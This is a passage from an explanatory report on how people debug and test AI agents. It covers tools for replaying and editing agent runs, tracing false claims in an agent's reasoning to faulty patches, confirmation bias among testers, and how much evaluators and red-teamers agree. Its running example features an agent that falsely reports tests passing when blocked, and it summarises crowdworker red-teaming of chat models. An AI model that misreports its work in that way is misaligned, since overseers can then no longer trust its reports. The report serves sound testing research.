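| Found the bug in the code-repair agent | 3 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| Found the bug in the agent that sets up software | 3 of 5 | 1 of 6 |

The AgentStepper group has only five people on the bug tasks because Hutter and Pradel excluded one who already knew the agents. They describe the differences on both bug tasks as statistically significant, but this seems doubtful with such small groups. Fisher's exact test gives about a 20% chance, on each task, of a gap at least this large in the tool's favour if the tool made no difference.

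A plausible reason for AgentStepper's advantage on the repair agent is that it showed the state of the code. A tool call reported success, and the log contained that message, but AgentStepper showed that the code had not changed. Testers can make the same comparison without special software by checking the agent's account of its changes against the files.

Both bugs were in the program around the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people find mistakes in the model's reasoning. Participants also worked with completed runs that the researchers had loaded into the tool, so they could not use its main interactive feature, which lets a developer pause a live agent and change a prompt or a tool's result.

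### What people change when they can edit a run

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a Microsoft study by Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), focuses on debugging by editing messages. The researchers first interviewed five developers, who complained about reading long conversations between agents and having to restart a run from the beginning to test each change. They then built AGDebugger, which saves the agents' state before every message so that a user can go back to any message, edit it and let the agents continue from there.

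The researchers tried the tool on a team of five agents that had failed two research questions. One question was how many at-bats the Yankees player with the most walks had in the 1977 season. The agents exchanged 71 messages and gave a wrong answer. In the first part of the study, six people looked for the errors in both runs, using the full tool for one and a version without editing for the other. They found that one agent had misread a table of statistics, that the agent in charge had given it instructions that were too general, and that the team tended to choose a famous player instead of the right one.

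Participants using the full tool read for about 10 of their 15 minutes before they tried any edits. Five of the six preferred it to the reduced version, but their descriptions of the errors were no better with it. Being able to edit did not noticeably help them find errors in that time.

In the second part, eight other people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. They made 24 edits, 14 of which made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the agent to sort the table by walks before reading the first row. Five edits simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Nobody changed the agents' underlying configuration, apparently because they were afraid of breaking something.

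Only two of the eight got the right answer, both by editing messages near the beginning. One of them told the agents to look for the answer with code instead of searching the web. The run succeeded, but it didn't show which step had gone wrong in the original, because the new plan didn't use the table. An edit that makes a run succeed doesn't necessarily reveal why the original failed, so a tester who wants to find the cause should change as little as possible.

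Participants also needed to know how the agents worked. Some asked the web-browsing agent to visit three sites before answering, but it could carry out only one action per instruction. An edit can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the suspected cause.

### From a wrong claim to a wrong patch

Most wrong statements in an agent's reasoning do no damage, so finding one is not enough to explain a failure. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 400 runs in which four models whose chain of thought can be read tried to solve 100 programming tasks. Each run ended with a patch, a proposed change to the code.

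The researchers used an AI model to extract every checkable claim about the task, such as what an existing function does or what the user requires. Each run contained 191 claims on average. An AI agent then checked the claims against the original code and the documentation. After correcting for its false alarms, the researchers estimate that at least 9.6% of the claims were wrong. Even among successful runs, 96.7% contained at least one claim that the checker judged wrong. Often the agent that made the mistake noticed it later, or its patch did not depend on it.

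Two of the researchers worked backward from the 188 patches that failed their tests. They first corrected each patch so that it passed and met the requirements, which showed them what had been wrong with it. Then they read the agent's whole chain of thought, looking for false claims that could have led to those defects. They found 182 such claims across 127 of the 188 runs. Only about one in 26 of the faulty claims in the failed runs was directly linked to a defect.

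In one run, the agent had to stop ordinary users from creating certain reserved tags on a forum. It considered whether to treat capital and lowercase letters as different and settled on "Probably exact", meaning that it would. But the forum's software converts every tag to lowercase before storing it, so an ordinary user could type LOCKED and create the reserved tag "locked". A reader can look for words like "probably", which here marked a guess the agent never checked.

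The researchers then tested each link by replaying the run to just before the agent submitted its patch, sending a message that corrected the one false claim, and asking the agent to revise its work. In 162 of the 182 replays (89.0%), the revised patch fixed the linked defect. The changes were small, with a median of 13 lines, and were made where the corrected claim suggested they should be.

Only 21 of the corrections (11.5%) made the whole task succeed. Many patches had other defects, and in some cases, including the forum's tags, the tests did not cover the behaviour the agent had just fixed. If the researchers had checked only whether the run now passed, they would have wrongly rejected most of these claims.

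Wang, Huang and colleagues take the 89% as confirmation that the claims caused the defects. It is good evidence of a link, but it doesn't prove causation, because telling the agent what was true and asking for a revision also pointed it to the defect. The two newer models fixed the defect every time, while the older ones fixed it 77.0% and 87.2% of the time, which suggests that the result partly measures how well a model acts on a correction. The researchers ran each correction once and report no comparison in which they only asked the agent to recheck its patch. The people who had identified a claim also judged whether the revision fixed the defect.

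In the other 61 failed runs, the researchers found no false claim that led directly to a defect. One agent wrote a patch by hand and declared 77 lines where there were 81, which cut the submitted file short. Another decided correctly which functions to move to a new file, but deleted one from the old file without ever adding it to the new one. Testers will miss such faults if they read only the reasoning, so they also have to check the edits.

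### Changing a step and running it again

Blaming a failure on step 4 implies that the agent would have succeeded if step 4 had been right. Changing the step and rerunning the agent tests this directly, and can also show that an error that looks serious made no difference. Wang, Huang and colleagues mention two automated tools, DoVer and AgentDebug, that intervene at a suspected step and rerun the agent.

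The test needs a comparison, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. A tester can restart the agent many times from the same point, keeping the mistake at step $t$ in half of the reruns and replacing it with a correct step in the other half. The effect of the mistake is then

$$\Delta_t = P(\text{success} \mid t \text{ corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid t \text{ kept}).$$

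Suppose the agent recovers from the mistake in 40% of reruns. A single corrected rerun then has a 40% chance of success even if the correction does nothing. If nine of ten corrected reruns succeed and only four of ten uncorrected ones do, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the correction about 3% of the time. When each run takes hours, 20 reruns may take too long, and a tester may have to do fewer and be less sure of the result.

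A failed rerun does not rule out the step as the cause either, because the agent may make a new mistake later or ignore the correction. Participants in the AGDebugger study often could not tell whether an edit had any effect. After several attempts, one used capital letters to tell the agents not to summarise the whole page. Epperson and colleagues suggest that late edits have less influence because the model still receives all the earlier messages. The two newer models in the faulty-claims study acted on every correction, so current agents may be less likely to ignore corrections.

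Testers face a trade-off in choosing where to intervene. Changing an early step can alter everything after it, which makes the effect of the change hard to isolate. Wang, Huang and colleagues therefore waited until just before submission, when they could compare the old patch with the new one. This meant they tested whether the agent could repair the defect, but not whether it would have avoided the defect had it understood the task from the start.

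The content of the correction also matters. In the invented example, a tester could replace the note at step 4 with one that correctly names the function that reads dates. If the new note also explains how to repair that function, the rerun may succeed whatever caused the original failure. It would also help to compare this with a rerun in which the tester inserts a true statement of similar length that is unrelated to the suspected mistake.

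Even a clear result can leave two possible causes, such as steps 4 and 11 in the example. The decisive step is the earlier one, but a developer might prefer to fix the behavior behind step 11, since running all the tests would catch other mistakes too.

Finally, a tester who reruns an agent has to restore its environment as well as the transcript. AGDebugger returns the browsing agent to the page it was on, but it cannot restore the full state of the website. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Testers who expect to rerun an agent therefore need to set up a resettable environment before the failure happens.

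## Does looking for confirmation make testers miss flaws?

It can, mainly when the tester's idea of a flaw is narrower than the flaw. Someone who has traced one failure to its cause usually guesses when the agent will fail again, then tries more cases that fit the guess. Psychologists have studied this habit since 1960. Software researchers have since found that testers mostly check the behaviour a specification describes, but it is much less clear that this makes them miss defects. The people in these experiments were solving puzzles or testing ordinary software, so any lesson for testing AI agents is an inference.

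### Three habits with one name

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The term covers at least three habits, and a tester can have one without the others.

The best-studied habit is the positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis on cases where it predicts that the effect will occur. For example, a tester who has seen an agent report success on a project that had no tests to run might suspect that missing tests cause such false reports, and then give the agent more projects without tests. Each of these projects could still prove the tester wrong, because the agent might report honestly.

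A tester may also read an ambiguous result as support. If the agent writes that "the main steps are complete", a suspicious tester may find the wording evasive. But the wording is evidence only if it is more common in false reports than in true ones. Let $F$ mean that the report is false and $E$ that it contains the phrase. Then

$$\frac{P(F\mid E)}{P(\text{not }F\mid E)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not }F)}\times\frac{P(E\mid F)}{P(E\mid \text{not }F)}.$$

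Suppose a tester looks for a phrase that appears in 60% of false reports and 50% of true ones. If the tester starts out thinking a report is equally likely to be true or false, finding the phrase should raise the probability that it is false to only about 55%. Treating the phrase as strong evidence would be the same mistake that *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) describes in experiments on judging personality. People who had to find out whether someone was an extrovert often asked what that person would do to liven up a party, even though introverts and extroverts give similar answers to that question.

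Finally, even a tester who chooses good tests and reads them correctly may stop too early, after a few results that agree with the belief. Some novices in Vessey's debugging study stopped too early. They were so sure of an early idea that they never checked their repair.

Most of the experiments measure only which tests people choose. They say little about how people interpret the results or when they stop.

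### Wason's number puzzle

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They tried to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter told them whether each set fitted. They could announce a rule whenever they liked and, if it was wrong, carry on for up to 45 minutes.

The rule is any three numbers in increasing order, but most people who see 2, 4, 6 think of something like "increasing by 2". They try sets like 6, 8, 10, and become more confident each time they hear that one fits. These tests can never show that the guess is wrong, because every set that increases by 2 also fits the real rule. Trying 2, 4, 7 would show it at once, because that set fits the rule but doesn't increase by 2.

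Six of the 29 people got the rule right on their first announcement, and 22 announced at least one wrong rule. The six who were right the first time had proposed 1.79 sets that contradicted their current idea for every set that fitted it. Among those whose first announcement was wrong, the ratio was 0.24.

This doesn't prove that contradictory tests made the difference, since people who were good at the puzzle may have both tested more widely and thought of better rules. A wrong announcement carried little penalty, so some people may have announced a rule just to find out whether it was right. Wason had also deliberately chosen a rule much broader than the one most people would think of, and positive tests are useless in that situation.

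### When a positive test can reveal the error

Klayman and Ha's main point is that looking for cases that contradict a belief is different from testing cases where the belief predicts no effect. Which kind of test can reveal an error depends on how the belief differs from the truth. For someone who believes that the rule is "increasing by 2", the possibilities include these:

| True rule | The belief is | Positive test that reveals the error | Negative test that reveals the error |
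|---|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | Too narrow | None | 2, 4, 7 fits |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | 1, 3, 5 does not fit | None |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | 1, 3, 5 does not fit | 4, 6, 2 fits |
| Increasing by 2 | Correct | None | None |

A tester rarely knows which row applies, but may know roughly how common the effect is. Let $H$ be the set of cases in which the tester expects the effect, and $T$ the set in which it really occurs. A positive test contradicts the belief with probability $z^+=P(\text{not }T\mid H)$, and a negative test does so with probability $z^-=P(T\mid \text{not }H)$. Klayman and Ha show that

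$$z^+ = 1-\frac{P(T)}{P(H)}+\frac{1-P(H)}{P(H)}\,z^-.$$

If the tester's rule covers about as many cases as the true one, so that $P(H)\approx P(T)$, this becomes

$$z^+\approx\frac{1-P(T)}{P(T)}\,z^-.$$

When an effect occurs in 10% of cases, a positive test is nine times as likely as a negative one to show that the rule is wrong. This is because few cases fall inside the rule and many fall outside it, where exceptions are slow to find. Testers often look for uncommon failures, so positive testing is usually a reasonable way to begin.

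The advantage depends on the belief having roughly the right scope. A tester who has seen one failure can easily form a belief that is too narrow, because the case has many features and the tester may base the belief on one that isn't essential.

### A belief that is too narrow

Suppose a tester gives an agent a series of coding tasks, each with an instruction to run the project's tests and report the result. The tester believes the agent gives false reports only when the tests are missing. In fact, it does so whenever something blocks its work, such as missing tests, a missing permission, or a package that won't install.

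| Case the tester tries | Prediction if only missing tests matter | Prediction if any obstacle matters |
|---|---|---|
| No tests, small project | False report | False report |
| No tests, large project | False report | False report |
| Tests present, nothing in the way | Honest report | Honest report |
| Tests present, no permission to run them | Honest report | False report |
| Tests present, a required package won't install | Honest report | False report |

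Only the last two cases can reveal the wider rule. The tester could try a hundred projects without tests, get a false report every time, and still not discover it. Running an ordinary task with working tests wouldn't reveal it either, although that is a negative test. Advice to "try to prove yourself wrong" is therefore incomplete. The tester also needs a rival explanation, such as "perhaps any obstacle does this", and a case in which the two explanations predict different results.

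The same cases would also reveal the opposite mistake. A tester who believed that any obstacle triggers false reports, when only missing tests do, would expect a false report when the agent lacked permission. An honest report would show that the belief was too broad.

A tester who has no rival explanation can still learn from known failures. Suppose that 5% of tasks have no tests, another 15% have tests but contain some other obstacle, and the agent gives a false report in all of these. A tester who picks a random task with tests has a 16% chance (15 in 95) of exposing the wider rule. Picking a random false report raises the chance to 75%, because 15 of every 20 false reports come from tasks with tests.

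Klayman and Ha's positive test strategy includes examining known cases of the effect, so even a tester who looks only at expected and actual failures can discover that a belief is too narrow. But the known failures have to come from outside the tester's own experiments. If the tester has collected false reports only from projects without tests, each one will seem to support the belief. User complaints or a random sample of transcripts would be better sources.

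The tester can also compare how often the problem occurs with how often the supposed cause does. If 20% of tasks in a random sample have false reports and only 5% lack tests, missing tests can explain at most a quarter of the false reports. The rest must have other causes, which this comparison doesn't identify.

Real agents are less predictable than this. If the agent gives a false report in only 30% of the runs in which it lacks permission, there is a 17% chance that five such runs will all look honest. Nine runs reduce that chance to 4%. Klayman and Ha extend their analysis to such noisy cases, where one contradictory result is not enough to disprove a belief. They conclude that a tester should choose the kind of test whose chance of contradicting the belief most exceeds the error rate that even the best rule would have.

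Rewards may also push testers towards cases they already expect to fail. Klayman and Ha cite experiments in which people who were rewarded for each good outcome tended to repeat what had worked. If a team or a contest pays testers for every failure they provoke, a tester can expect to earn money by trying another project without tests, but might earn nothing by trying one with a missing permission.

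### Experiments with software testers

In most of the software experiments, the tester starts out believing that the program works. A tester who tries to confirm that belief chooses tests they expect the program to pass, and may find no failures. A red-teamer who tries to confirm a suspected flaw instead chooses cases in which they expect the agent to fail. They may then find plenty of failures but have a poor idea of how far the flaw extends.

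*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people tended to test only the functions described in the program's specification. People with more expertise did this somewhat less, as did people with a more complete specification. The most advanced participants were senior undergraduates and graduate students in computer science.

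Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, counted a test as positive if it used input the program should accept, and as negative if it used input the program should reject. They found that participants preferred positive tests regardless of their expertise, how complete the specification was, or whether the program contained errors. In a second study, participants thought aloud while testing, and their hypotheses came mainly from the specification.

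*The effects of confirmation bias and time pressure in software testing* (Salman, 2019) reports an experiment that tested whether time pressure worsens confirmation bias. The participants were 42 master's students at the University of Oulu in Finland, more than 80% of whom had less than six months of testing experience. They designed test cases on paper for MusicFone, an application that recommends artists and plans trips to their concerts. Half had 30 minutes and frequent reminders of the time, and the others had an hour.

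The researchers classified 371 valid test cases as consistent if they checked something stated in the specification. For example, testing whether the application made a travel plan was consistent, but testing what happened to the plan when the user moved somewhere else was not, because the specification did not cover it. The students wrote many more consistent test cases than other ones (r = 0.60, where 0.50 counts as large). The students with less time felt more hurried, but their preference for consistent tests was slightly weaker, a difference that could have been due to chance.

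Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, ran three replications and combined the results with those of the original experiment. The preference for consistent tests appeared again, and time pressure significantly increased it in the combined results, which changed the original conclusion about time. Results differed between sites, for reasons the researchers could not identify. The combined analysis is better evidence than the original experiment, which was too small to rule out a modest effect.

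Working testers also say that time pressure pushes them towards confirming that software meets its specification rather than testing beyond it. *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?* (Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), which has a co-author from the telecommunications company Ericsson, reports interviews with 12 software testers and identifies 20 influences on this choice. Experience had the opposite effect to time pressure, and it also affected which kind of test people did first. The interviews show what testers think influences them, in a single setting with dedicated testing teams, and do not measure how strong each influence is.

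Other evidence on experience is mixed. Calikli and Bener gave developers and testers versions of Wason's puzzles, instead of examining the tests they wrote, and found no effect of years of experience as such. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017), a review of 65 papers, reports that people with training in logical reasoning showed less bias on these measures. Experienced people who no longer worked in development or testing also showed less bias than those who still did. Knowing a product well may help people think of tests outside the specification without making them better at number puzzles, which could explain why the interview and puzzle results differ.

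### Are more consistent tests a sign of bias?

A tester has good reasons to begin with the specification. It describes the functions users are most likely to need, and if those don't work, unusual cases hardly matter. It also states what the program should do, so a tester who goes beyond it has to decide what the right result is. The form the Oulu students filled in had a column for the expected output, which may have made consistent tests more attractive.

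The label "consistent" doesn't show whether a tester was trying to make the program fail. For example, the researchers counted entering letters in a phone number field as consistent if the specification said the field rejects letters. Leventhal and colleagues would have counted the same test as negative. A test that follows the specification can also expose a defect, because programs often don't do what their specifications require.

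The researchers also calculated a bias score for each student, and it was hard for anyone to get a low one. They had a list of 18 possible consistent test cases and 50 inconsistent ones. If a student wrote $c$ of the first kind and $i$ of the second, the score was

$$z=\frac{c}{18}-\frac{i}{50},$$

and anything above zero counted as confirmation bias. Students wrote about nine valid test cases on average. Someone who wrote nine would have needed at least seven inconsistent ones to avoid a positive score. All 42 students scored above zero, including a few who had written almost equal numbers of both kinds.

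The large difference in the raw counts doesn't depend on this score, and it shows that the students gave most of their attention to the specification, but not why. They may have believed that the program worked, lacked ideas for other tests, or planned to do the obvious ones first. Six of the 21 students who had an hour stopped early, so at least some weren't short of time.

If testers start with the specification and move on to other cases later, a short session would contain mostly consistent tests even if the tester had no bias. This could also explain why testers under time pressure write relatively fewer unusual tests. The interview study found that experience affects which kind of test comes first, which suggests that researchers should record the order of the tests as well as the totals.

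### Do testers miss defects because of it?

The Oulu experiment doesn't show whether looking for confirmation makes testers miss flaws, because the students only designed their tests and never ran them. A student with few inconsistent test cases might have found as many defects as anyone else if the tests had been run.

The most direct evidence is a 2013 experiment by Causevic and colleagues, in which participants in industry wrote tests first and then the code to pass them. They wrote significantly more positive tests than negative ones, and the negative tests were more likely to detect defects. It is unclear exactly how the researchers told the two kinds of test apart. Even if the classification was sound, the finding doesn't mean that testers should write only negative tests, because the first few tests of a neglected area may find many defects and later ones far fewer.

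Mohanani and colleagues also report that Calikli and Bener's work linked higher bias to more defects in released software. But researchers can't randomly assign people a level of bias, and teams whose members do badly on reasoning puzzles may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they write code.

The case that looking for confirmation makes testers miss flaws rests more on logic than on measurement, and how many they miss this way is unknown. Testers who never leave the specification will miss any defect that appears only outside it. In Itkonen and colleagues' field study, an experienced tester found a failure outside the specification by upgrading the software in the middle of a project, against the company's advice. Testers may miss more flaws in agents, because agents' specifications cover much less of what they might do.

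### What helps

Telling people about confirmation bias probably isn't enough. Mohanani and colleagues note that warnings, descriptions of the bias and a little personal feedback rarely work, while extended training can be expensive. The teachers at Oulu encouraged students in every lecture to think of inconsistent test cases, but the students still wrote mostly consistent ones. The study had no comparison group without that encouragement, so it may have helped somewhat.

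Mohanani and colleagues describe changing the task instead of the person. In a version of Wason's puzzle that Klayman and Ha discuss, the experimenter called sets of numbers that fitted the rule "DAX" and all others "MED", instead of answering "yes" or "no". People did much better on this version, although they ran even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests on both.

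A tester of agents could do the same by asking when the agent reports honestly as well as when it reports falsely. In the earlier example, the tester might guess that the agent is honest whenever a project has tests. Positive tests of that guess would use projects with tests, and a varied set of these would eventually include one whose tests the agent couldn't run. Nobody has shown that this helps people who test agents, but it takes little effort to try.

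Similar instructions can help language models. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language model set-ups up to 45 turns each on an expanded version of Wason's puzzle, counting the same model with and without written reasoning as two set-ups. They tried every set-up with the usual instructions, with the DAX and MED version, and with an instruction to take one property of the last test and try its opposite.

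| Average share of rules found | Usual instructions | Try the opposite | DAX and MED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six set-ups that reasoned before answering | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five set-ups that did not | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Models that answered immediately did worse on average with the DAX and MED instructions, perhaps because they had to keep track of two rules. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are considerably stronger. The hidden rules were generally broad, as in Wason's original experiment, so the test favours instructions that increase negative testing.

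The results give a reason not to judge testers only by their choice of tests. Three sizes of the Qwen3 model found more rules when they reasoned before answering, even though they chose fewer tests that contradicted their guesses, relative to tests that confirmed them. For the largest, the share of rules found rose from 33% to 41%, while the ratio of contradictory to confirming tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Better hypotheses apparently made up for a more one-sided choice of tests.

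The studies of software testers suggest dividing the work. The interview study recommends that other project members review a set of tests, and that several people design it where resources allow. The replication study proposes automating consistent tests so that people can concentrate on the others. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither study tested whether its suggestion helps find more defects. A reviewer who has read the same specification as the test designer may also overlook the same cases.

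A language model might supply some of the missing ideas. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* (Salman, Waseem and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary evidence that ChatGPT-4.0, when asked to design test cases, also favoured those consistent with the specification. The paper proposes a system of cooperating AI agents to counteract this tendency in both people and models, but the researchers have not yet shown that it works. Until they do, a team that uses a model to suggest tests should at least ask it separately for cases that the specification leaves out, and check whether the answers really are different.

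## How much do the flaws found depend on who is looking?

The flaws found depend a great deal on who is looking. When two professionals examine the same product, often only a third to a half of the problems found by either are found by both. Experts who read the same agent transcripts seem to differ about as much. The best evidence comes from usability evaluation. Research on software testing helps show what a second tester adds, and a few studies have measured how much people agree when they judge AI systems.

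### Two measures of agreement

When people search freely, researchers usually measure any-two agreement. If one person reports the set of flaws $A$ and another reports $B$, it is the number that both found divided by the number that either found:

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

In *Is What You See What You Get?*, Sauro, Atkins and colleagues had four researchers watch the same 16 videos of people booking a flight. One researcher reported 14 problems and another reported 17. Together they found 21 different problems, 10 of which were on both lists, so their agreement was 10/21, or 48%. For larger groups, researchers average this figure over all pairs.

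The share of the known problems that each person finds depends on how many people looked. Sauro points out in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* that someone working alone always finds 100% of the known problems, and two people who find none of the same problems still find 50% each on average.

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, suits a different situation, in which two readers answer the same fixed list of questions. For *AlphaDiana*, two people separately read 42 transcripts and decided whether each contained any of 17 kinds of error, such as misreading a tool's output or skipping a necessary check. *AlphaDiana* reports that they gave the same answer in 86.8% of the 714 decisions, yet kappa was only 0.472. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance:

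$$p_e = \frac{p_o-\kappa}{1-\kappa} = \frac{0.868-0.472}{1-0.472} = 0.75.$$

Two people who answered at random, but said "yes" as often as these readers did, would have agreed three times out of four. Chance agreement is this high because most of the errors were absent from most of the transcripts.

Based on the reported figures, both readers saw an error in about 57 of the decisions, only one did in about 94, and neither did in about 563. Most of the decisions they agreed on were therefore ones where neither saw an error. Any-two agreement excludes those decisions and is 57/151, or 38%.

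Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts who labelled transcripts of AI systems doing research agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.067. They had labelled nearly everything as correct, so they would have agreed about 92% of the time by chance. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) describes the same problem in its comparison of AI judges with human annotators, where kappa fell slightly below zero for violations that almost never occurred, despite high raw agreement. Both kappa and raw agreement are hard to interpret without knowing how often the raters reported a flaw.

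Kappa doesn't work for an open search because it requires a count of the flaws that neither person reported. MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* notes that the researchers who introduced any-two agreement considered kappa and decided against it.

### The evaluator effect

Different evaluators of the same system report different problems, which is called the evaluator effect. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) describes four experiments in which people inspected a design and commented on it. Individual evaluators found only 20% to 51% of the problems.

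Evaluators agree more when they watch real users struggle than when they inspect a design and guess what will trouble its users, but they still don't agree very much. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators analysed the same four videotaped sessions. They detected 93 problems in total, of which 20% were detected by all four evaluators and 46% by only one.

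*The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed eleven studies. Average agreement between two evaluators who used the same method on the same system ranged from 5% to 65%. Both novice and experienced evaluators disagreed, and about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. Evaluators disagreed even when they followed a strict step-by-step procedure. Hertzum and Jacobsen blame vague procedures, vague goals that lead people to try different tasks, and vague criteria that allow almost anything to count as a problem.

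The usability consultant Rolf Molich tested how much the evaluator matters by giving the same product to several professional teams. In his first study, four teams reported 162 problems with a calendar program, and only one of these problems appeared on all four lists. In his fourth, 17 teams evaluated a New York hotel's website and reported 340 issues. Of these, 205 were reported by only one team, and the teams that found them rated 61 of the 205 as serious or critical. Eight of the teams had inspected the site themselves and nine had tested it with users, but *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing* (Lauesen and Musgrove, 2005) found no significant difference between the results of the two techniques.

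Molich's teams could largely choose their own tasks and users, so they weren't all looking at the same thing. Sauro collected 33 agreement figures from the literature and found a median of 27%. In the nine cases where evaluators watched the same sessions, the median was 59%. Some of those nine came from tiny studies, three of which had only two evaluators. When Sauro and colleagues later added two more results, the average for studies of this kind fell to 48%.

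In an experiment reported in *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), nineteen experienced professionals, in two groups, analysed recorded sessions with five users. On average, each reported about a third of the problems that their group found. For problems that at least one person considered critical or serious, the average share was higher, at 50% in one group and 40% in the other. But the professionals also disagreed about severity. Of the problems that several people reported, 24% in one group and 30% in the other were rated critical by one person and minor by another.

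All of these figures depend on deciding when two reports describe the same problem. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators test a product and match their findings, then asked ten specialists to match the same findings independently. The evaluators and the specialists fundamentally disagreed about which problems were alike. In the flight-booking study, the four researchers reduced 119 notes to 38 problems by merging duplicates and removing suggestions and observations. Keeping those would have lowered average agreement from 41% to about 36%.

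People who test agents face the same difficulty. In the invented example from the first section, one reader might report that the agent misread the log, and another that it never reran the two failing tests. A team that records both as "claimed success without checking" will report more agreement between readers than a team that records them as separate flaws.

### Another person or another method?

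If two testers find different defects, a team could gain by adding a tester, by having its testers use different methods, or both. Mäntylä and Itkonen (2013), in *More testers*, discuss an earlier experiment by Wood and colleagues that makes it possible to compare these options:

| Who tested | Average share of defects found |
|---|---|
| One tester | 56.5% |
| Two testers using the same method | 72.1% |
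| Two testers using different methods | 74.8% |

Adding a second person using the same method raised the share by 15.6 percentage points, and giving that person a different method added another 2.7. So most of the benefit people attribute to combining methods may come from having more testers.

Two testers still found less than the 81% ($1-(1-0.565)^2$) they would have found if their successes had been independent and every defect equally easy to find. This is probably because both tended to find the same easy defects. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues show mathematically in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that the gain from combining techniques depends on how their successes and misses overlap, as well as on how good each one is. Team leaders adding a second tester should therefore ask what that person is likely to notice that the first would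 miss.

The method still matters. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (2012), Juristo, Vegas and colleagues had 455 students at four universities look for seven planted defects in each of up to three small programs. The researchers chose defects that all three methods could reveal, so students could not miss one because their method was unable to reveal it. Equivalence partitioning and branch testing, which are two ways of designing tests, worked equally well, and both worked better than reading the code.

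Mäntylä and Itkonen also asked whether a fixed number of hours is better spent on one careful tester or several hurried ones. In their experiment with 130 students, five people who had two hours each found 71% more defects than one person with no time limit, who took 9.9 hours on average. But Mäntylä and Itkonen also cite data from software reviews in which one inspector reading for four hours found 18% of the defects, while two reading for two hours each found 16%.

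Larger groups also produce more duplicate reports and more reports of defects that don't exist, and somebody has to sort them. Mäntylä and Itkonen recommend taking this into account when choosing the size of the group. Sorting probably takes longer when each report concerns an agent's transcript of several hundred steps. Testers who have only two hours may also spend most of that time learning the task.

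Experience helps people find more problems, although it doesn't seem to make them agree. Mäntylä and Itkonen cite a study in which three novices together found as many usability problems as one specialist. In the flight-booking study, even the most experienced researcher, who had watched over 10,000 sessions, found only 26 of the 38 problems. The least experienced, with about 100 sessions, found 17, and another with more than 500 found 14. Four people are too few to establish a trend. In a 2006 study from Sauro's collection, practitioners and students watched the same sessions, and average agreement was 37% within each group.

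Expertise can matter much more when finding a flaw requires special knowledge, as it did for some failures in Itkonen and colleagues' field study. A team testing an agent that prepares tax returns would probably gain more by adding a tax adviser than by adding another software tester.

### Busy testers and skilled testers

People who red-team language models can contribute unevenly. In the largest early study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get chat models built by the AI company Anthropic to say harmful things. About 50 of them (15%) made about 80% of the attempts, an average of more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 for everyone else.

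This doesn't show who was good at finding flaws. The company paid most of the crowdworkers for each set of five conversations, so they could earn more by working faster. Some reused a template and changed a word or two each time, making many attempts with little thought about whether they would reveal anything.

Ganguli and colleagues therefore estimated effectiveness separately, using an AI model's ratings of the chat model's most harmful reply in each conversation. Effectiveness varied widely from person to person. The researchers had assigned people to chat models at random, so easier targets are unlikely to explain why some people did better. Correcting for the most prolific and the most effective people didn't change the study's main conclusions about which models were harder to red-team.

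But a tester who is effective in this sense may not find many different flaws. Suppose one tester makes 600 attempts, and 60 succeed, all by exposing the same weakness. Another makes 30 attempts, and six succeed, exposing five different weaknesses. The second tester has a tenth as many successes but has given the developers much more to fix. Ganguli and colleagues sorted a sample of attempts by topic but did not count how many distinct weaknesses each person found.

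The participants were crowdworkers whose expertise the researchers did not know, and the models were chat assistants that would now be over four years old. The study is therefore a poor guide to how much experts differ when they test agents. But it gives teams a reason to record attempts, successes and distinct flaws separately, especially if pay or recognition depends on the total.

### Experts reading the same transcripts

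The three experts who annotated failed runs for Zhang and colleagues had no such incentive to hurry. Together they spent about 27 minutes on each run. If the agent failed to find a fact online, the expert had to visit the websites to see whether the agent could have found it there.

Zhang and colleagues divided the runs among three experts, so at first only one expert labelled each run. The three then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and each checked another's labels. This probably improved the labels, but it doesn't show how often the three would have chosen the same step independently.

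Later projects had several people label each run before any discussion. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs and measured first-round agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Annotators agreed more on which component of the system was responsible (0.72) than on which step was (0.64).

Zhao and colleagues, whose annotators started from an AI model's draft, report higher agreement, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.94 depending on the label. The draft may have pointed both annotators to evidence they would otherwise have missed, or it may have led them to accept the same mistake. These kappas are therefore weaker evidence of how much people would agree without a draft.

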